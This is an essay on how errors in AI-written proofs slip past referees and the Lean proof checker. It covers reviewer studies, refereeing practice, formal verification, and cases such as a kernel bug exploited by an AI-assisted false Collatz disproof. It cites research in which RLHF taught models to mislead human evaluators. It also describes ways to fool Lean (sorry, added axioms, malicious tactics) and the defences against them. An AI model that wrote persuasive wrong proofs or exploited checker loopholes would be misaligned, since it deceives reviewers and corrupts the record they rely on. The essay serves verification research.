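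The finding that people can miss errors they know how to recognise probably does carry over to AI-written proofs. A reviewer of clinical trials should know what proper randomisation looks like, so ignorance is unlikely to explain most of these misses. The reviewers who overlooked the unsupported conclusions and the students who accepted a proof of the converse could all have compared the argument with its conclusion, but many didn't. Specialists can make this mistake too, and outsiders can make it in addition to mistakes that come from not knowing the field.

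Lack of time may be one reason reviewers miss errors. *Impact of interventions to improve the quality of peer review* reports that in a *BMJ* trial of reviewer training, untrained reviewers spent about 108 minutes on a review and trained reviewers spent about 117. It also pools four trials with 616 reviewers and finds that training did not improve the quality of reports, although the estimate is imprecise. These trials don't show how many more errors reviewers would have found in ten hours. Testing that would require giving comparable reviewers different amounts of time.

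### What outsiders cannot look up

Outsiders do badly on tasks that depend on specialist knowledge, even with plenty of time. Rein and colleagues (2023) showed this with *GPQA*, a set of difficult multiple-choice questions written by experts in biology, physics and chemistry. People who had or were pursuing a PhD in the relevant subject answered 65% correctly. Skilled people from other fields had unrestricted web access and spent more than half an hour per question on average, but they answered only 34% correctly, compared with the 25% expected from guessing.

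AI models have since overtaken the experts on GPQA, so it is no longer very useful for measuring AI. The human scores are still informative because the outsiders were not in a great hurry and nobody was trying to persuade them. Of the experiments here, this one comes closest to isolating the effect of missing knowledge.

This result probably overstates the problem for someone checking a proof. The question writers earned bonuses when outsiders answered incorrectly, so they had a reason to write questions that were unusually hard for outsiders. The outsiders also had to find an answer, whereas the reader of a proof only has to test a complete argument. Expertise doesn't guarantee a correct answer either, since the experts would have scored only 74% even ignoring the clear mistakes they later recognised.

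A reviewer outside the speciality can find the right source but not see why its exact wording matters. This could easily have happened with ChatGPT's solution to First Proof's Problem 5.

### Wrong answers that persuade

In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen and colleagues (2024) studied the effect of persuasive writing. RLHF, or reinforcement learning from human feedback, trains a model to give answers that people approve of. The researchers gave people three to ten minutes to judge each answer a model gave to questions about long passages, and each program it wrote. After RLHF, people approved of more of the answers, although the model was no better at the tasks. The share of wrong answers that people accepted rose by about 24 percentage points for the reading questions and 18 for the programs.

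The models in this experiment are now old, and nobody was checking a mathematical proof. The short time limit also makes it hard to tell how much of the effect would remain if people could check without one. But the result shows that developers can unintentionally make an AI system's errors harder to notice. If a developer rewards a model for proofs that outsiders find convincing, the model may learn to write its weak steps so that outsiders do not question them.

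An author's reputation can sway mathematicians too. Weber and colleagues describe an experiment in which 190 mathematicians rated how persuasive they found an argument, from 0 to 100. Half of them learned that it came from a textbook by J. E. Littlewood, a famous mathematician, and their ratings averaged 17 points higher. The argument was not a proof, and the effect vanished when the researchers tried some real but fairly simple proofs. This is roughly what one would expect if people rely on the author's name when they can't judge an argument by reading it, as outsiders often can't with a research proof.

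AI-written proofs have no famous author, but they can still sound confident when they are wrong. In *The AI Research Assistant*, Bui-Thanh (2026) asked an AI model for a general formula about numerical integration, which estimates the area under a curve from a few measurements. The output included a claim of "a thorough verification", but the formula was missing some factorials. Bui-Thanh, who works on computational mathematics at the University of Texas at Austin, found the error because he was checking the algebra at each step. He could also compare the general formula with the first two cases, which his students had worked out by hand. A second AI model then produced the correct formula.

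We can't tell from one anecdote about one formula how many readers would have noticed the error. But an outsider could have caught this kind of error by trying a small case. The announcement that somebody has already verified the formula mostly makes such a check seem unnecessary.

Human authors also build up track records, which readers use to decide which papers to check most carefully. *The Shape of Math To Come* (2025) imagines a single AI system writing 100 papers a day, and points out that readers would have no such guide. If 99 of the papers were correct, a person checking them all would spend most of the day confirming correct work and might miss a subtle error in the remaining one. The effects of trust and time are hard to separate here, because a reader who has found 99 papers correct is both tired and inclined to expect another correct one.

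### People checking AI-written proofs in 2026

More recent studies do ask people to check AI-written proofs, but mostly to grade the AI. First Proof recruited specialists to do this. *RMA* (2026), which tests a system of AI agents on research problems, had at least three experts review each problem. It instructed them to report uncertainty instead of guessing, and to mark a solution incorrect if it relied on a false or inapplicable result. For one set of First Proof problems, a solution counted as correct or incorrect only if every expert agreed, and as inconclusive otherwise. This is a sensible way to grade a proof, but it does not show what a reader from another field would have missed.

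*Scaling Mathematical Proof Supervision from Structured Textbooks* (2026) has a larger sample of 600 items, 100 from each of six subjects. An AI checker examined each item eight times before people annotated it. The annotators found a substantive error in 7.5% of the items that the checker had passed all eight times. That share rose to 30% for items that it had passed seven times out of eight.

That study used its annotators' judgments as the standard of correctness, so it could not count any error that both they and the AI checker missed. This hardly matters if textbook mathematics contains few errors that only specialists can see, but it would matter a great deal for research proofs, where both are likely to miss the same errors if neither knows the field.

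Researchers could use First Proof's referee reports to build a better test. They could give the same flawed proofs to mathematicians at various distances from the field and vary one condition at a time. They could give some readers two hours and others two weeks, provide a specialist's summary of the cited theorems, or rewrite the proof in clumsy prose without changing the mathematics. If the summary helped much more than the extra time, that would be good evidence that missing knowledge was the main problem.

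### False alarms

Reviewers also report errors that are not there. In Inglis and Alcock's experiment, 5 of the 12 mathematicians and 7 of the 18 students rejected the argument that Selden and Selden call valid. By this measure the mathematicians were no better than the students. Some of the mathematicians' objections concerned style, though, such as one complaint that the author had most of the ingredients for a proof but hadn't put them in the right order.

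AI checkers raise false alarms as well. In *AI has its own style in mathematical proving* (2026), an AI judge flagged 29 errors in AI-written proofs, and two people with mathematical training confirmed 26 of them. The other three proofs were correct. The judge had compared them with a longer human proof that also covered cubes, and counted the missing cube case as an error although the statement did not ask for it. In *Scaling Mathematical Proof Supervision from Structured Textbooks*, the AI checker's false rejection rate was 18.1%, about twice its false acceptance rate.

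A false alarm can be hard to dismiss, because somebody has to understand both the proof and the objection. One example comes from ten results that OpenAI announced on 1 August 2026, two months before it released 722 manuscripts. Sienicki and Sienicki (2026), in *A Human Audit of OpenAI's AI-Generated Mathematical Proofs*, examine 18 reports and notes by reviewers, at least one for each result. An early audit, to which they had contributed, reported that a condition in the sixth proof was the wrong way round.

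That proof is about games played many times at once. A common method in this subject is to pick rounds one by one and track the players' chance of winning all the rounds picked so far. Suppose that chance is 50%. If the players win those rounds, suppose their chance of losing each remaining round is, on average, more than 20%. Then at least one remaining round has more than a 20% chance of a loss, and adding it brings the chance of winning all the picked rounds below 40%. Repeating this step lowers the chance further.

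The paper's condition was about the chance of losing, written as the symbol for winning a round with a bar over it to mean "not". Software that extracted the text from the PDF dropped the bar, so the reviewers saw a condition about winning. Their objection was plausible, and one could even have found a counterexample to the altered formula. They withdrew the objection after they looked at the typeset page.

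None of the three causes of missed errors explains this mistake, because the reviewers had read a damaged copy. Someone familiar with such games would probably have expected a condition about losing and checked the original, but that is a guess. The same fault could also hide a real error. If an author had put a bar where there should be none, the extraction software would have dropped it, and a reviewer reading the extracted text would have seen a correct formula.

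Sienicki and Sienicki report that no confirmed substantive error in a main result remains on the record. They organised the review project, so they are not independent of it, and they point out that the 18 documents did not necessarily come from 18 independent reviewers. Three of the ten results have only one report each. The reviewers checked to different depths, and some accepted parts of the argument without rederiving them.

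To keep such differences visible, the audit uses four outcomes:

- **Confirmed mathematical error:** someone has established a false statement, an invalid inference, a violated hypothesis or a counterexample.
- **Unresolved proof gap:** the proof does not justify a necessary step well enough for others to verify it.
- **Expository omission:** a derivation is missing or compressed, but a reader can recover it without changing the claim.
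- **Verification incomplete:** the reviewer did not check deeply enough to say whether the step is right or wrong.

The eighth result falls under "verification incomplete". One of its two reviews recommends minor revisions, and the other recommends major revisions because several analytic steps are too compressed to check fully. Neither review confirms an error. Averaging the two recommendations would hide the fact that somebody still needs to examine those steps.

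"Verification incomplete" is a useful verdict for outside reviewers, who otherwise have to choose between approving a step they don't understand and raising what may be a false alarm. For example, a reviewer of the first result recalculated a central constant, about 0.6044, and found the argument consistent, but did not claim to have rederived every estimate behind it. An editor who receives that report knows which estimates to send to a specialist.

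## How do mathematics referees check proofs, and what do they let through?

The specialist who referees a paper for a journal is often the only person who checks the proof before publication. For *Checking correctness in mathematical peer review*, Greiffenhagen (2024) interviewed 87 journal editors and 8 people who work for publishers, and collected about a hundred referee reports. At the most prestigious journals, editors first ask senior mathematicians for a quick opinion on whether the result is important. If the opinions are good, the editors ask someone else, often younger, to check the proof. They usually ask only one person, because checking is so slow that they don't like to take up two people's time.

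The interviewees said they spend eight to ten hours on a typical paper. One said 50 hours was not unusual, and another had once done nothing but referee for about six weeks.

### What editors expect

Editors disagree about how much a referee should check. In 2009 Geist and colleagues sent a questionnaire to 27 editors, of whom only 13 replied. Six thought a referee should check all the proofs in detail, though one of them said that checking some was realistically enough. Another five thought a referee should check only some. These editors have read many referee reports, and their average guess was that 52% of referees do a good job of checking correctness (61% at top journals and about 43% at middling ones).

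Referees can be just as modest about their work. Rowland, who has refereed more than 90 papers, says in *How to referee a math paper* (2024) that he usually can't certify that a paper is correct, because the authors worked on it for months and he can spare a few days or, more realistically, hours. He makes an exception when he has worked with all of a paper's ideas himself. According to *Accepted proofs* (2023), a referee owes the journal a serious effort to verify the details, but the author remains responsible for their correctness. One of Greiffenhagen's editors put the author's responsibility at 100% and the referee's at 85%.

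Some of the referees whose reports Greiffenhagen collected certify that everything in the paper is correct, while others admit that they did not check every step. An editor who has already held a paper for a long time may publish it on the basis of a sketchy report. A reader from another field can't tell from the published paper how carefully anyone checked it.

### Where referees look

Few referees read a proof line by line. Andersen (2020), in *Acceptable gaps in mathematical proofs*, concludes from interviews with mathematicians that refereeing limits some of the gaps authors leave on purpose. But according to Greiffenhagen, the seven mathematicians Andersen interviewed typically did not check every detail. They compared the results with what they already knew and looked closely only at what seemed surprising or suspicious.

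A specialist often knows where the difficulty must be. One of Greiffenhagen's interviewees described opening a 70-page paper at page 37, because he had thought about the problem before and knew that "this is where the action has to be." Another, who had recently refereed a 34-page paper, had read the first part carefully and believed the second because it was plausible.

Referees also get suspicious when a paper's methods seem too weak for its theorem. Suppose somebody claims to prove that no fraction squares to 2, using only the ordinary rules for adding, subtracting, multiplying and dividing. The theorem is true, but the same rules hold for all real numbers, so the argument would also prove that no real number squares to 2. That is false, because the square root of 2 is a real number. The referee therefore knows that the proof contains an error before finding it. A correct proof has to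 use something special about whole numbers, such as the fact that each is either odd or even. In a research paper, only someone who knows the field is likely to know which methods are too weak.

Weber and Mejia-Ramos (2011), in *Why and how mathematicians read proofs*, interviewed nine successful mathematicians at an American university. One said he doesn't always follow every step, even when he referees. He asks whether the theorem is likely to be true, finds the big idea of the proof and sees whether it works. If it does, he expects the details will probably work too.

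Checking individual steps has its own limits. If a proof has 100 steps, a referee is 99% sure of each one, and errors are independent, the chance that every step is right is only about 37%. Mathematicians are usually much more confident than this in a published theorem. Weber and Mejia-Ramos suggest that they also judge whether the overall method works, in which case a slip in the details may not matter. D'Alessandro (2023), in *Transferable and Fixable Proofs*, calls a proof "fixable" if other experts could correct its mistakes. A referee who checks only the big idea is trusting that the proof is at least fixable.

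These are mostly mathematicians' own accounts of what they do, and such accounts can be wrong. Inglis and Alcock (2018) cite a survey in which 92% of mathematicians said they commonly skim a proof in a respected journal before reading it in detail. The eye-tracking study of research papers found no sign of this initial skimming.

Referees rarely find a clear mistake, according to editors in Greiffenhagen's study. More often they find a step they can't follow, which one editor described as "a spot where a miracle happens." The author can usually explain the step, but sometimes the explanation doesn't satisfy the referee, who still can't find an error. One editor could not get anyone to give an opinion on a paper, and learned why only by talking to someone at a party. People in the field doubted the result but had not found a mistake, and an outsider would have found no published objections.

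### When an AI system wrote the proof

Many mathematicians read a proof differently depending on its author's reputation. In a survey by Weber and colleagues, 83% of 118 mathematicians said they are often very confident in a proof in a respected journal because they trust its author. Among 54 mathematicians with refereeing experience, 39% said the same about papers they referee and 41% disagreed. In an earlier interview study, one mathematician said he would work hard to justify a puzzling step in a friend's proof, but would be less inclined to do so for a student.

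This cue does not transfer well to AI. The editors in Greiffenhagen's study trust an author only in areas where that author has done good work, and it is hard to judge an AI system by its record in this way. ChatGPT's solutions in First Proof ranged from essentially flawless to rejected, and developers replace their models every few months. If an eminent mathematician submits an AI-written proof, referees may trust it because of the mathematician's record, even though that record comes from different proofs written in a different way.

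Judging whether a theorem is plausible also helps referees less than it used to. It would not have exposed ChatGPT's error in First Proof's Problem 5, because the theorem was true. Referees can't simply distrust surprising results either, now that Claude has found a counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture.

Comparing a result with known cases still works, because it doesn't depend on who wrote the proof. All nine mathematicians in Weber and Mejia-Ramos's study said that examples increase their confidence in a proof. But an AI system can test its claims on the standard examples before anyone else sees them. The remaining errors will then tend to be ones that those examples don't expose, so a referee who repeats the tests will learn less.

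Asking whether the methods are strong enough should work as well as before if the referee is a specialist. The editors' habit of reading every word once the level of detail drops should too. In First Proof, the detail often dropped at the hardest step.

Referees' riskiest habit is skipping the parts that look routine. A human expert might get a hard estimate wrong but would be unlikely to invent a proposition and attribute it to a well-known paper, as ChatGPT did in First Proof. A referee who went straight to the hard estimate could miss an invented citation earlier in the proof. When a proof is AI-written, someone needs to open the cited papers, even where the citation looks ordinary.

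### Three proofs that got unusual attention

Refereeing worked very well on Andrew Wiles's 1993 proof of Fermat's Last Theorem. By Greiffenhagen's account, two referees spent a summer on it and emailed Wiles questions every day. One of them, Nick Katz, kept asking about steps he couldn't follow. Wiles answered easily until Katz asked about a step that Wiles couldn't explain, which turned out to be a fundamental flaw. Katz had not noticed the flaw when he sat through an earlier lecture course in which Wiles presented the proof.

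Katz found the error partly because he could question an author who understood the proof and could recognise that he had no answer. Someone who submits an AI-written proof without understanding it can only pass the questions on to a model. The model's answer may be good, or it may be a fluent argument with another error, and the referee then has to check that argument too.

The Kepler conjecture is that no arrangement of equal balls fills space more densely than the pyramids grocers make with oranges. In 1998 Thomas Hales announced a proof that combined a long written argument with a huge computer calculation. The *Annals of Mathematics* assigned a dozen referees to check it. After several years, they said they were 99% certain the proof was correct but could not check all of the computer work. The journal published the paper in 2005.

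*Machine-Assisted Proofs (ICM 2018 Panel)* (2018) remarks that the paper "took seven years not to be completely refereed." It also quotes the reviewer for *Mathematical Reviews*, which publishes summaries of papers. The reviewer wrote that nobody had managed to check all the details, but most of the mathematical community assumed the proof was correct. Hales later led a team that produced a formal proof, and the paper describing it took another three years to referee.

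The referees of Hales's paper helped outsiders by saying publicly what they had not checked. Most papers that a referee has only partly checked carry no such warning.

The third case is the abc conjecture, which is about whole numbers with no common factor that satisfy a + b = c. In 3 + 125 = 128, for example, the only primes that divide any of the numbers are 2, 3 and 5, and their product, 30, is much smaller than 128. The conjecture is that examples this extreme are, in a precise sense, rare. In 2012 Shinichi Mochizuki of Kyoto University posted a proof several hundred pages long, written in a theory he had spent years developing mostly alone. Weber and colleagues cite a writer who thought mathematicians might have dismissed the proof as the work of a crank if Mochizuki had not had a record of strong results.

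In 2018 two German number theorists, Peter Scholze and Jakob Stix, spent a week in Kyoto discussing Shinichi Mochizuki's proof of the abc conjecture with him. They concluded that one step, Corollary 3.12, had no valid proof. Much of the dispute is about whether several copies of the same mathematical object can be treated as one. Scholze and Stix said that they could, and that this made the crucial inequality useless. Mochizuki replied that keeping the copies apart was essential to the theory, which his critics had misunderstood. In 2021 a journal run by his own institute published the papers. He was its chief editor but took no part in the decision. Scholze repeated the objection in a review of the published version.

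To judge the objection, one has to understand the theory well enough to know whether the copies can be identified, and very few people have tried to learn it. An outsider can't settle the question by counting experts, checking whether a journal accepted the proof, or noting that no one has found a counterexample to the abc conjecture.

### Errors that stay in print

Around 1990 Vladimir Voevodsky, who later won a Fields Medal, and Mikhail Kapranov published a theorem in an abstract part of topology. In 1998 Carlos Simpson posted a counterexample but could not say which step of their proof was wrong, so readers did not know which of the two conflicting arguments contained the mistake. Voevodsky and Kapranov had considered a similar objection and convinced themselves that it did not apply. Voevodsky did not accept that the theorem was false until 2013.

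He later explained that both authors had strong reputations by 1998, and that other researchers stopped using their theorem but never challenged them about it. He also thought mathematicians hardly ever check a technical argument in detail if they trust its author and it resembles arguments they know are correct. AI-written proofs often resemble correct arguments too, since models learn from the same literature.

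Voevodsky's case is not isolated. *Some instructive mathematical errors* (Brent, 2021) describes significant errors by highly regarded mathematicians, some of which went undetected for many years after publication. Brent also found an error in a refereed journal that had already led at least one later author to make further errors. Aaronson's *More Wrong Things I Said in Papers* recalls four substantive errors in his own published papers, which students and colleagues later pointed out. None affected the main message of its paper.

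Nobody knows how common such errors are. A 1935 book by Maurice Lecat lists 500 published errors by 330 mathematicians, but a list of known errors doesn't give a rate. *Some Data on the Frequency of Errors in Mathematics Papers* (Lamport, 2022) covers 84 papers from one small field. Lamport calls the data meagre and says they seem to be the only data on the subject. Gehrunger's 6% figure is more recent, but it comes from arXiv preprints, so it doesn't show what referees let through.

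Counting published corrections would not help much either. Castillo-Ramirez (2026), in *Could AI help correct the mathematical literature?*, writes that journals rarely publish them and that many errors are known only as folklore among experts. He used AI to check a few dozen published papers in areas that interest him. It flagged mistakes in five, and he confirmed all five. One was his own 2023 paper, whose theorem still seems to hold, but some of the others stated theorems that have counterexamples. Specialists who have heard about an error can avoid relying on it, but an outsider or an AI system may cite the paper as it stands.

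Editors interviewed by Greiffenhagen said that errors usually come to light when somebody tries to use a result or prove it another way. Often that person is the author. One interviewee withdrew his paper from *Inventiones Mathematicae*, a leading journal, after he read the final page proofs and found a serious mistake that the referee had missed. Another was watching a doctoral student present a result and realised that it could not be true. The student's calculations were fine, but he had relied on a published paper that contained a mistake.

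In *Why and how mathematicians read proofs: further evidence from a survey study* (2014), mathematicians said they commonly read published proofs for insight rather than to check correctness. In the survey that Weber and colleagues describe, 72% said it was not uncommon for them to believe a proof because a journal had published it. If readers trust the referee and the referee trusted the author, a proof may have been checked much less than the number of people involved suggests.

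### Does a proof become trustworthy through use?

In 1979 Richard DeMillo, Richard Lipton and Alan Perlis argued that mathematicians come to trust a theorem through a social process. In their view, a proof is a message to other mathematicians, who criticise it, simplify it, generalise it and use it in their own work. Each activity is a chance to find a mistake, and confidence in the theorem grows when none is found. They were criticising program verification, which tries to prove by formal methods that software is correct. They argued that these proofs were so long and dull that nobody would pass them around, so mathematicians could not come to trust them in this way.

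DeMillo and Lipton now apply the argument to OpenAI's 722 manuscripts. They note that 162 came with machine-checked Lean proofs, but say that such a check conveys only one bit of information, verified or not, and no understanding. Manuscripts now cost almost nothing to produce, while mathematicians' attention is as limited as ever. They challenge AI companies to choose one theorem, submit an abstract to an American Mathematical Society meeting, and send someone who can explain the proof and answer the audience's questions.

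The social process is a good test of whether anybody understands a proof, but a weaker test of whether the proof is right, as Katz's experience of Wiles's lectures suggests. It also needs people to take part. One of Greiffenhagen's editors said that if nobody studies a paper, a mistake in it may remain. DeMillo and Lipton reply, in effect, that mathematicians have no duty to study what companies post online. That seems fair, but it doesn't help an editor or an engineer who has to decide whether to rely on one of those results.

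DeMillo and Lipton also predict that formal provers will always report failure on truly interesting theorems, because people will keep revising the underlying definitions. The Lean proofs of the Riemann hypothesis and of the six-sphere result are strong evidence against this prediction.

De Toffoli and Duede argue in *AI's Riemann "proof" is an empty triumph* that mathematicians should be able to understand a proof and share it. A mathematician can then, in principle, check it without trusting anyone else. They accept that informal proofs are full of gaps and small mistakes, and that many people regard formal proof as the gold standard. But they worry that a formal proof nobody can follow lacks something mathematicians want from proofs.

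That is a real loss for a specialist. But an outsider could check an informal proof "in principle" only by first becoming something like a specialist. Until then, the outsider has to choose whether to trust a referee or a piece of software.

Advocates of machine-checked proof say that software is better than referees at checking correctness. *When Proofs Are Abundant, What Is a Paper For?* (2026) quotes one who expects authors to submit a checked proof with their paper, leaving the referee to decide only whether the result is interesting. *Lectures on AI for Mathematics* (2026) points to the Kepler conjecture and the four-colour theorem, whose proofs were too complex for any one person to verify but now have formal versions. Nesterov (2026), in *Can AI truly prove anything?*, adds that mathematicians have long boasted of absolute proof based on David Hilbert's formal definition, but he knows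 of nobody who has submitted an article that strictly follows it.

The advocates can also point to errors that the social process missed. Lu, Deng and colleagues (2026), in *Long-horizon autoformalization of a core theorem underlying MIP\* = RE*, used AI agents to write a formal proof of a theorem behind a landmark result in quantum complexity theory. The work took 63 days and produced 126,367 lines of Lean. They corrected some side conditions and intermediate error bounds in the published proof, which specialists had relied on. The theorem itself was correct, and they improved an exponent in its error bound.

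Both sides could be right about different things. Discussing and using results seems to be a good way to learn which ideas matter and which theorems are roughly true, but readers can miss a wrong side condition for years. An outsider who wants to apply a theorem may need that condition to be correct.

### Rules for AI-written papers

The rules on AI-written papers mostly extend the old principle that authors are responsible for their work. In January 2023 arXiv told authors to report significant use of AI text generators, not to list these tools as authors, and to take full responsibility for a paper's contents, however they were produced. The Committee on Publication Ethics, whose guidance many journals follow, also says that an AI tool can't be an author. De Toffoli and Duede report that in the Leiden Declaration, drawn up in June 2026, an interdisciplinary group asks mathematicians to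 "affirm the humanity of authorship".

Some authors now describe their use of AI in detail. In *Majority-of-Three is Optimal* (2026), the first author found a proof and then used language models to look for a shorter one. The authors state that they checked and wrote all the mathematical claims themselves. AI played a larger part in *Parameterized Complexity of L_p-Lipschitz Constants for Input Convex Neural Networks* (2026), where it supplied critical ingredients of the proofs. The authors report that the AI's versions had gaps and flaws, and that some of its ideas were already in the literature. They wrote up every proof themselves.

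A referee learns from a statement like this that someone who understands the proof has worked through it and can answer the sort of questions Katz asked Wiles. A promise to take responsibility is less useful on its own, because a submitter who can't follow the proof can make it too.

Some editors also refuse papers that rely on results no journal has yet accepted. Applying this rule to AI-written manuscripts may help stop their errors from spreading through the refereed literature, but it would keep out correct papers that build on correct manuscripts while those manuscripts wait for a referee.

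## What does a machine-checked proof rule out?

Software checks every step of a formal proof, whereas referees skip steps that look routine, and readers usually can't tell which ones. In *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover*, Hales (2026) describes the software's check as exhaustive, down to the foundations of mathematics and the basic rules of logic. He has more reason than most to want such a check, because referees never finished checking his proof of the Kepler conjecture.

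### How Lean checks a proof

Programming languages sort data into types. For example, 3 is a natural number and "cat" is text. If a program multiplies 3 by "cat", a strict language won't run it, because multiplication needs two numbers. Lean applies the same idea to mathematics. Every statement is a type, and its proofs are the objects of that type, so proving a statement means constructing one of those objects. A false statement has no proofs, so its type has no objects.

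Leonardo de Moura, who created Lean, gave a small example in a talk in March (de Moura (2026), in *Lean*):

```
def odd (n : Nat) : Prop := ∃ k, n = 2 * k + 1

example : odd 3 := ⟨1, by decide⟩
```

The first line defines what it means for a natural number n to be odd. `Prop` is Lean's word for a statement, and ∃ means "there exists", so n is odd if n = 2k + 1 for some k. In the second line, the statement comes after the colon and the proof comes after `:=`. The proof is a pair whose first half is the number 1, which serves as k, and whose second half is a proof that 3 = 2 × 1 + 1. If the author wrote 2 instead of 1, the second half would have to prove that 3 = 5, and Lean would report an error.

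The author did not write out the second half. `decide` is a tactic, a program that looks for a proof, in this case by calculating. Other tactics rearrange equations or try known theorems, and AI systems can write whole proofs. None of these has to be reliable, because Lean turns whatever they find into a complete proof object and passes it to the kernel, which only checks that the object has the right type. The theorem is no less certain if an AI system makes ten thousand bad attempts before a good one.

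A lemma with hypotheses is a function. Its inputs are proofs of the hypotheses, and its output is a proof of the conclusion. Here is a cancellation rule like the one in the argument that 2 = 1:

```
theorem cancel (c x y : Nat) (hc : 0 < c)
    (h : c * x = c * y) : x = y :=
  Nat.eq_of_mul_eq_mul_left hc h
```

The input `hc` is a proof that c is positive, and `h` is a proof that cx = cy. The last line gets x = y from a theorem that comes with Lean. Anyone who uses `cancel` must supply both proofs. In the argument that 2 = 1, the number to cancel is a − b, which is zero, so the author would need a proof that 0 < 0. No such proof exists, so the argument can't continue.

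### Errors that cannot get through

In Lean, Smith's imaginary lemma about clocks would require an additional input, a proof that the number of hours is prime, even though Smith mentioned this condition only on the first page of his paper. Anyone who applied the lemma to a twelve-hour clock would have to supply a proof that 12 is prime. Without that proof, the kernel rejects the step, even if neither the author nor the reader has heard of the condition.

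Lean would catch most of the errors in First Proof in a similar way. ChatGPT had a property for almost every starting shape but needed it for every one, and Lean would not accept a proof of the first as a proof of the second. Its invented Proposition 9.1 would also produce an error, because a Lean proof can only use theorems that Lean already has. ProofCouncil would have had to prove its "known" fact about matroids or leave a visible gap. Lean would also have exposed the sign error in OpenAI's October manuscript, because nobody could have proved the hypothesis that the cited theorem needed.

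Lean also catches smaller errors. De Moura describes how Terence Tao, while formalising one of his own papers, could not get a tactic to finish a step. The step needed n − 3 to be greater than 0, but Tao had assumed only that n was greater than 2, which allows n = 3. He added a footnote to the published paper.

Lean's kernel rejects a proof with missing steps, even if any specialist could fill them in, so a failed check may only mean that the author left something out. A successful check shows that the theorem is true as stated in Lean, but that may not be the theorem the author intended. It also doesn't show that the informal proof in the accompanying paper is correct, because the formal proof may use a different argument.

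### An ordinary computer proof, audited

Mathematicians used computers in proofs long before most of them had heard of Lean. In an ordinary computer-assisted proof, part of the argument is a program's output. People have to check that the program calculates what the paper says it does, and that the output implies what the paper needs.

Zheng (2026), in *Computer-assisted Proof Under Audit*, examined a proof of this kind that *Communications in Mathematical Physics* published in 2025. It supports work on whether a smoothly flowing fluid can develop a singularity, a point where the equations break down. The program used exact arithmetic, so rounding was not a problem. Zheng still found 11 defects that affect the proof, including these:

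- **A test that is five times too weak.** The paper needs a certain quantity to be less than 1/4. The program tests a fifth of that quantity, which is between 0.15 and 0.16, so the test passes. The real quantity is more than 0.75.
- **A loop that never looks at single entries.** The program should check the sign of each number in a list. The programmer left out the index, so every pass tests the whole list at once. If the list contains both positive and negative numbers, the warning can never appear.
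- **An off-by-one error.** The list starts with item 0, so item 25 is in slot 26. The program takes slot 25.
- **A sum that is too small.** The paper allows 3 for a contribution whose bound is 5/2 + 65/23, which is about 5.3.

The journal version corrected none of these defects. Rerunning the program would only repeat the mistakes. Zheng claims that the published calculation fails to prove the theorem, not that the theorem is false. He also notes that a referee may need to know the mathematics, the numerical methods and the programming language to find such defects. A specialist in fluids could easily overlook a missing index in MATLAB code.

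In Lean, the calculation would have to produce an object whose type is the inequality the paper needs. A proof that a fifth of something is less than 1/4 has the wrong type. The faulty loop would also fail, because it would leave the later steps without a proof of any entry's sign.

Zheng used GPT-5.6 Sol to help search the paper and code, then confirmed each numerical defect with an exact calculation. He plans to publish a corrected proof that relies much less on machines, which is one way to solve the problem.

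### How to fool Lean

When Lean finishes processing a project, it prints "Build completed successfully", but this message guarantees less than it suggests. Sonny's *What "Lean-Verified" Means, and What It Does Not* presents seven tiny files that all produce it, although five seem to prove that 2 + 2 = 5 and another calls 1 a prime number. Three of the files use misleading definitions, which only a person who reads them will catch. The other tricks are easier to detect automatically.

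The simplest way to get an unproved step past Lean is to write the placeholder `sorry` where the proof should go. Lean prints a warning and carries on as if the step had a proof, which is useful in a draft. An author can also add an axiom, which is a statement Lean assumes without proof. The axiom could be the hard lemma, or even the theorem itself.

The command `#print axioms` exposes both. It lists every axiom a theorem depends on, including those used in its lemmas, and `sorry` appears in the list. Ordinary mathematics in Lean needs at most three standard axioms, one of which is a version of the axiom of choice. If the list contains anything else, someone should find out why it is there.

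Getting around the kernel takes more work. A Lean file can contain programs, including tactics, that run while Lean processes the file. A malicious program can add a false theorem to the environment, Lean's record of what it has accepted, without sending a proof to the kernel, and the build still succeeds. Replaying the proofs catches this because it sends every proof object through the kernel from a clean start.

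Even Lean's display can mislead. In *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* (2026), the security company Trail of Bits got Lean to show check marks beside a nonsensical proof of the theorem. The fault was in a function that cuts up text, not in the kernel, and Lean's developers have fixed it.

A tool called comparator combines several defences. Someone writes a short file containing only the theorem's statement. Comparator builds the untrusted code separately, normally in a sandbox so it can't do damage. It then exports the proof as plain data, which can't run anything, and checks it with the kernel. It also checks that the theorem matches the statement in the short file and that the proof uses no unexpected axioms. The Lean website's public leaderboard for AI systems counts only solutions that pass comparator.

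All of this still depends on the kernel being right.

### The false disproof of the Collatz conjecture

The Collatz conjecture says that every positive whole number eventually leads to 1 if you keep applying one rule. The rule halves an even number, and multiplies an odd number by 3 and adds 1. Starting from 6, this gives 3, 10, 5, 16, 8, 4, 2 and 1.

On 25 July 2026 Ramana Kumar published a Lean proof, written with AI assistance, that the conjecture is false. The proof contained no `sorry`, and the kernel accepted it. Three days later Kiran Gopinathan reduced it to a short proof of `False`, Lean's name for a statement that should have no proof. Every statement follows from `False`, so the same method would also have "proved" that the conjecture is true.

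de Moura (2026), in *Postmortem for Kernel Soundness Bug #14576*, traces the problem to the way the kernel handled certain definitions. One can define a family tree, for example, as a person together with a list of smaller family trees. Here the new type appears inside another type, the list. The kernel deals with such a definition by building a simpler auxiliary type. If the outer type had a parameter that its contents never used, that parameter disappeared from the auxiliary type, and the kernel never checked what the author had put there. Kumar's proof hid a meaningless expression in that spot and derived a contradiction from it.

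Lean's developers had a fix ready one hour after Gopinathan's report. De Moura describes the bug as a programming mistake, not a flaw in Lean's logic. Typing an ordinary definition could not have triggered it, because another part of Lean catches the bad expression before it reaches the kernel. The false proof used a program to send the definition straight to the kernel. Some people suggested restricting such programs. De Moura calls this misguided, since an attacker could also tamper with Lean's compiled files or memory, and the kernel has to reject bad definitions without outside help.

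According to the Lean (2026) release notes, someone could exploit the bug even against comparator, which did not then run a second kernel by default.

Kumar's proof had also passed nanoda, an independent kernel that Chris Bailey wrote in a different programming language. Nanoda did not have the same bug, but the version that passed the proof was a week old and had an unrelated bug, which made it wrongly accept the expression that Lean's kernel never checked. An up-to-date nanoda would have rejected the proof. A third checker, lean4lean, had the same bug as the official kernel because this part of it was copied from there.

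It seems unlikely that one proof would exploit two unrelated bugs by chance. Kumar thinks the timing was a coincidence, but he can't rule out that the AI model had seen the public report of nanoda's bug.

Lawrence Paulson, a pioneer of the proof assistant Isabelle, was skeptical of rechecking proofs with independent checkers. In *Why is it all in the kernel?* (2026), he compares storing proof objects for these checkers to towing a spare car everywhere, only to find that it doesn't start either. He knew of no case in which an independent checker had caught an error that a kernel had let through.

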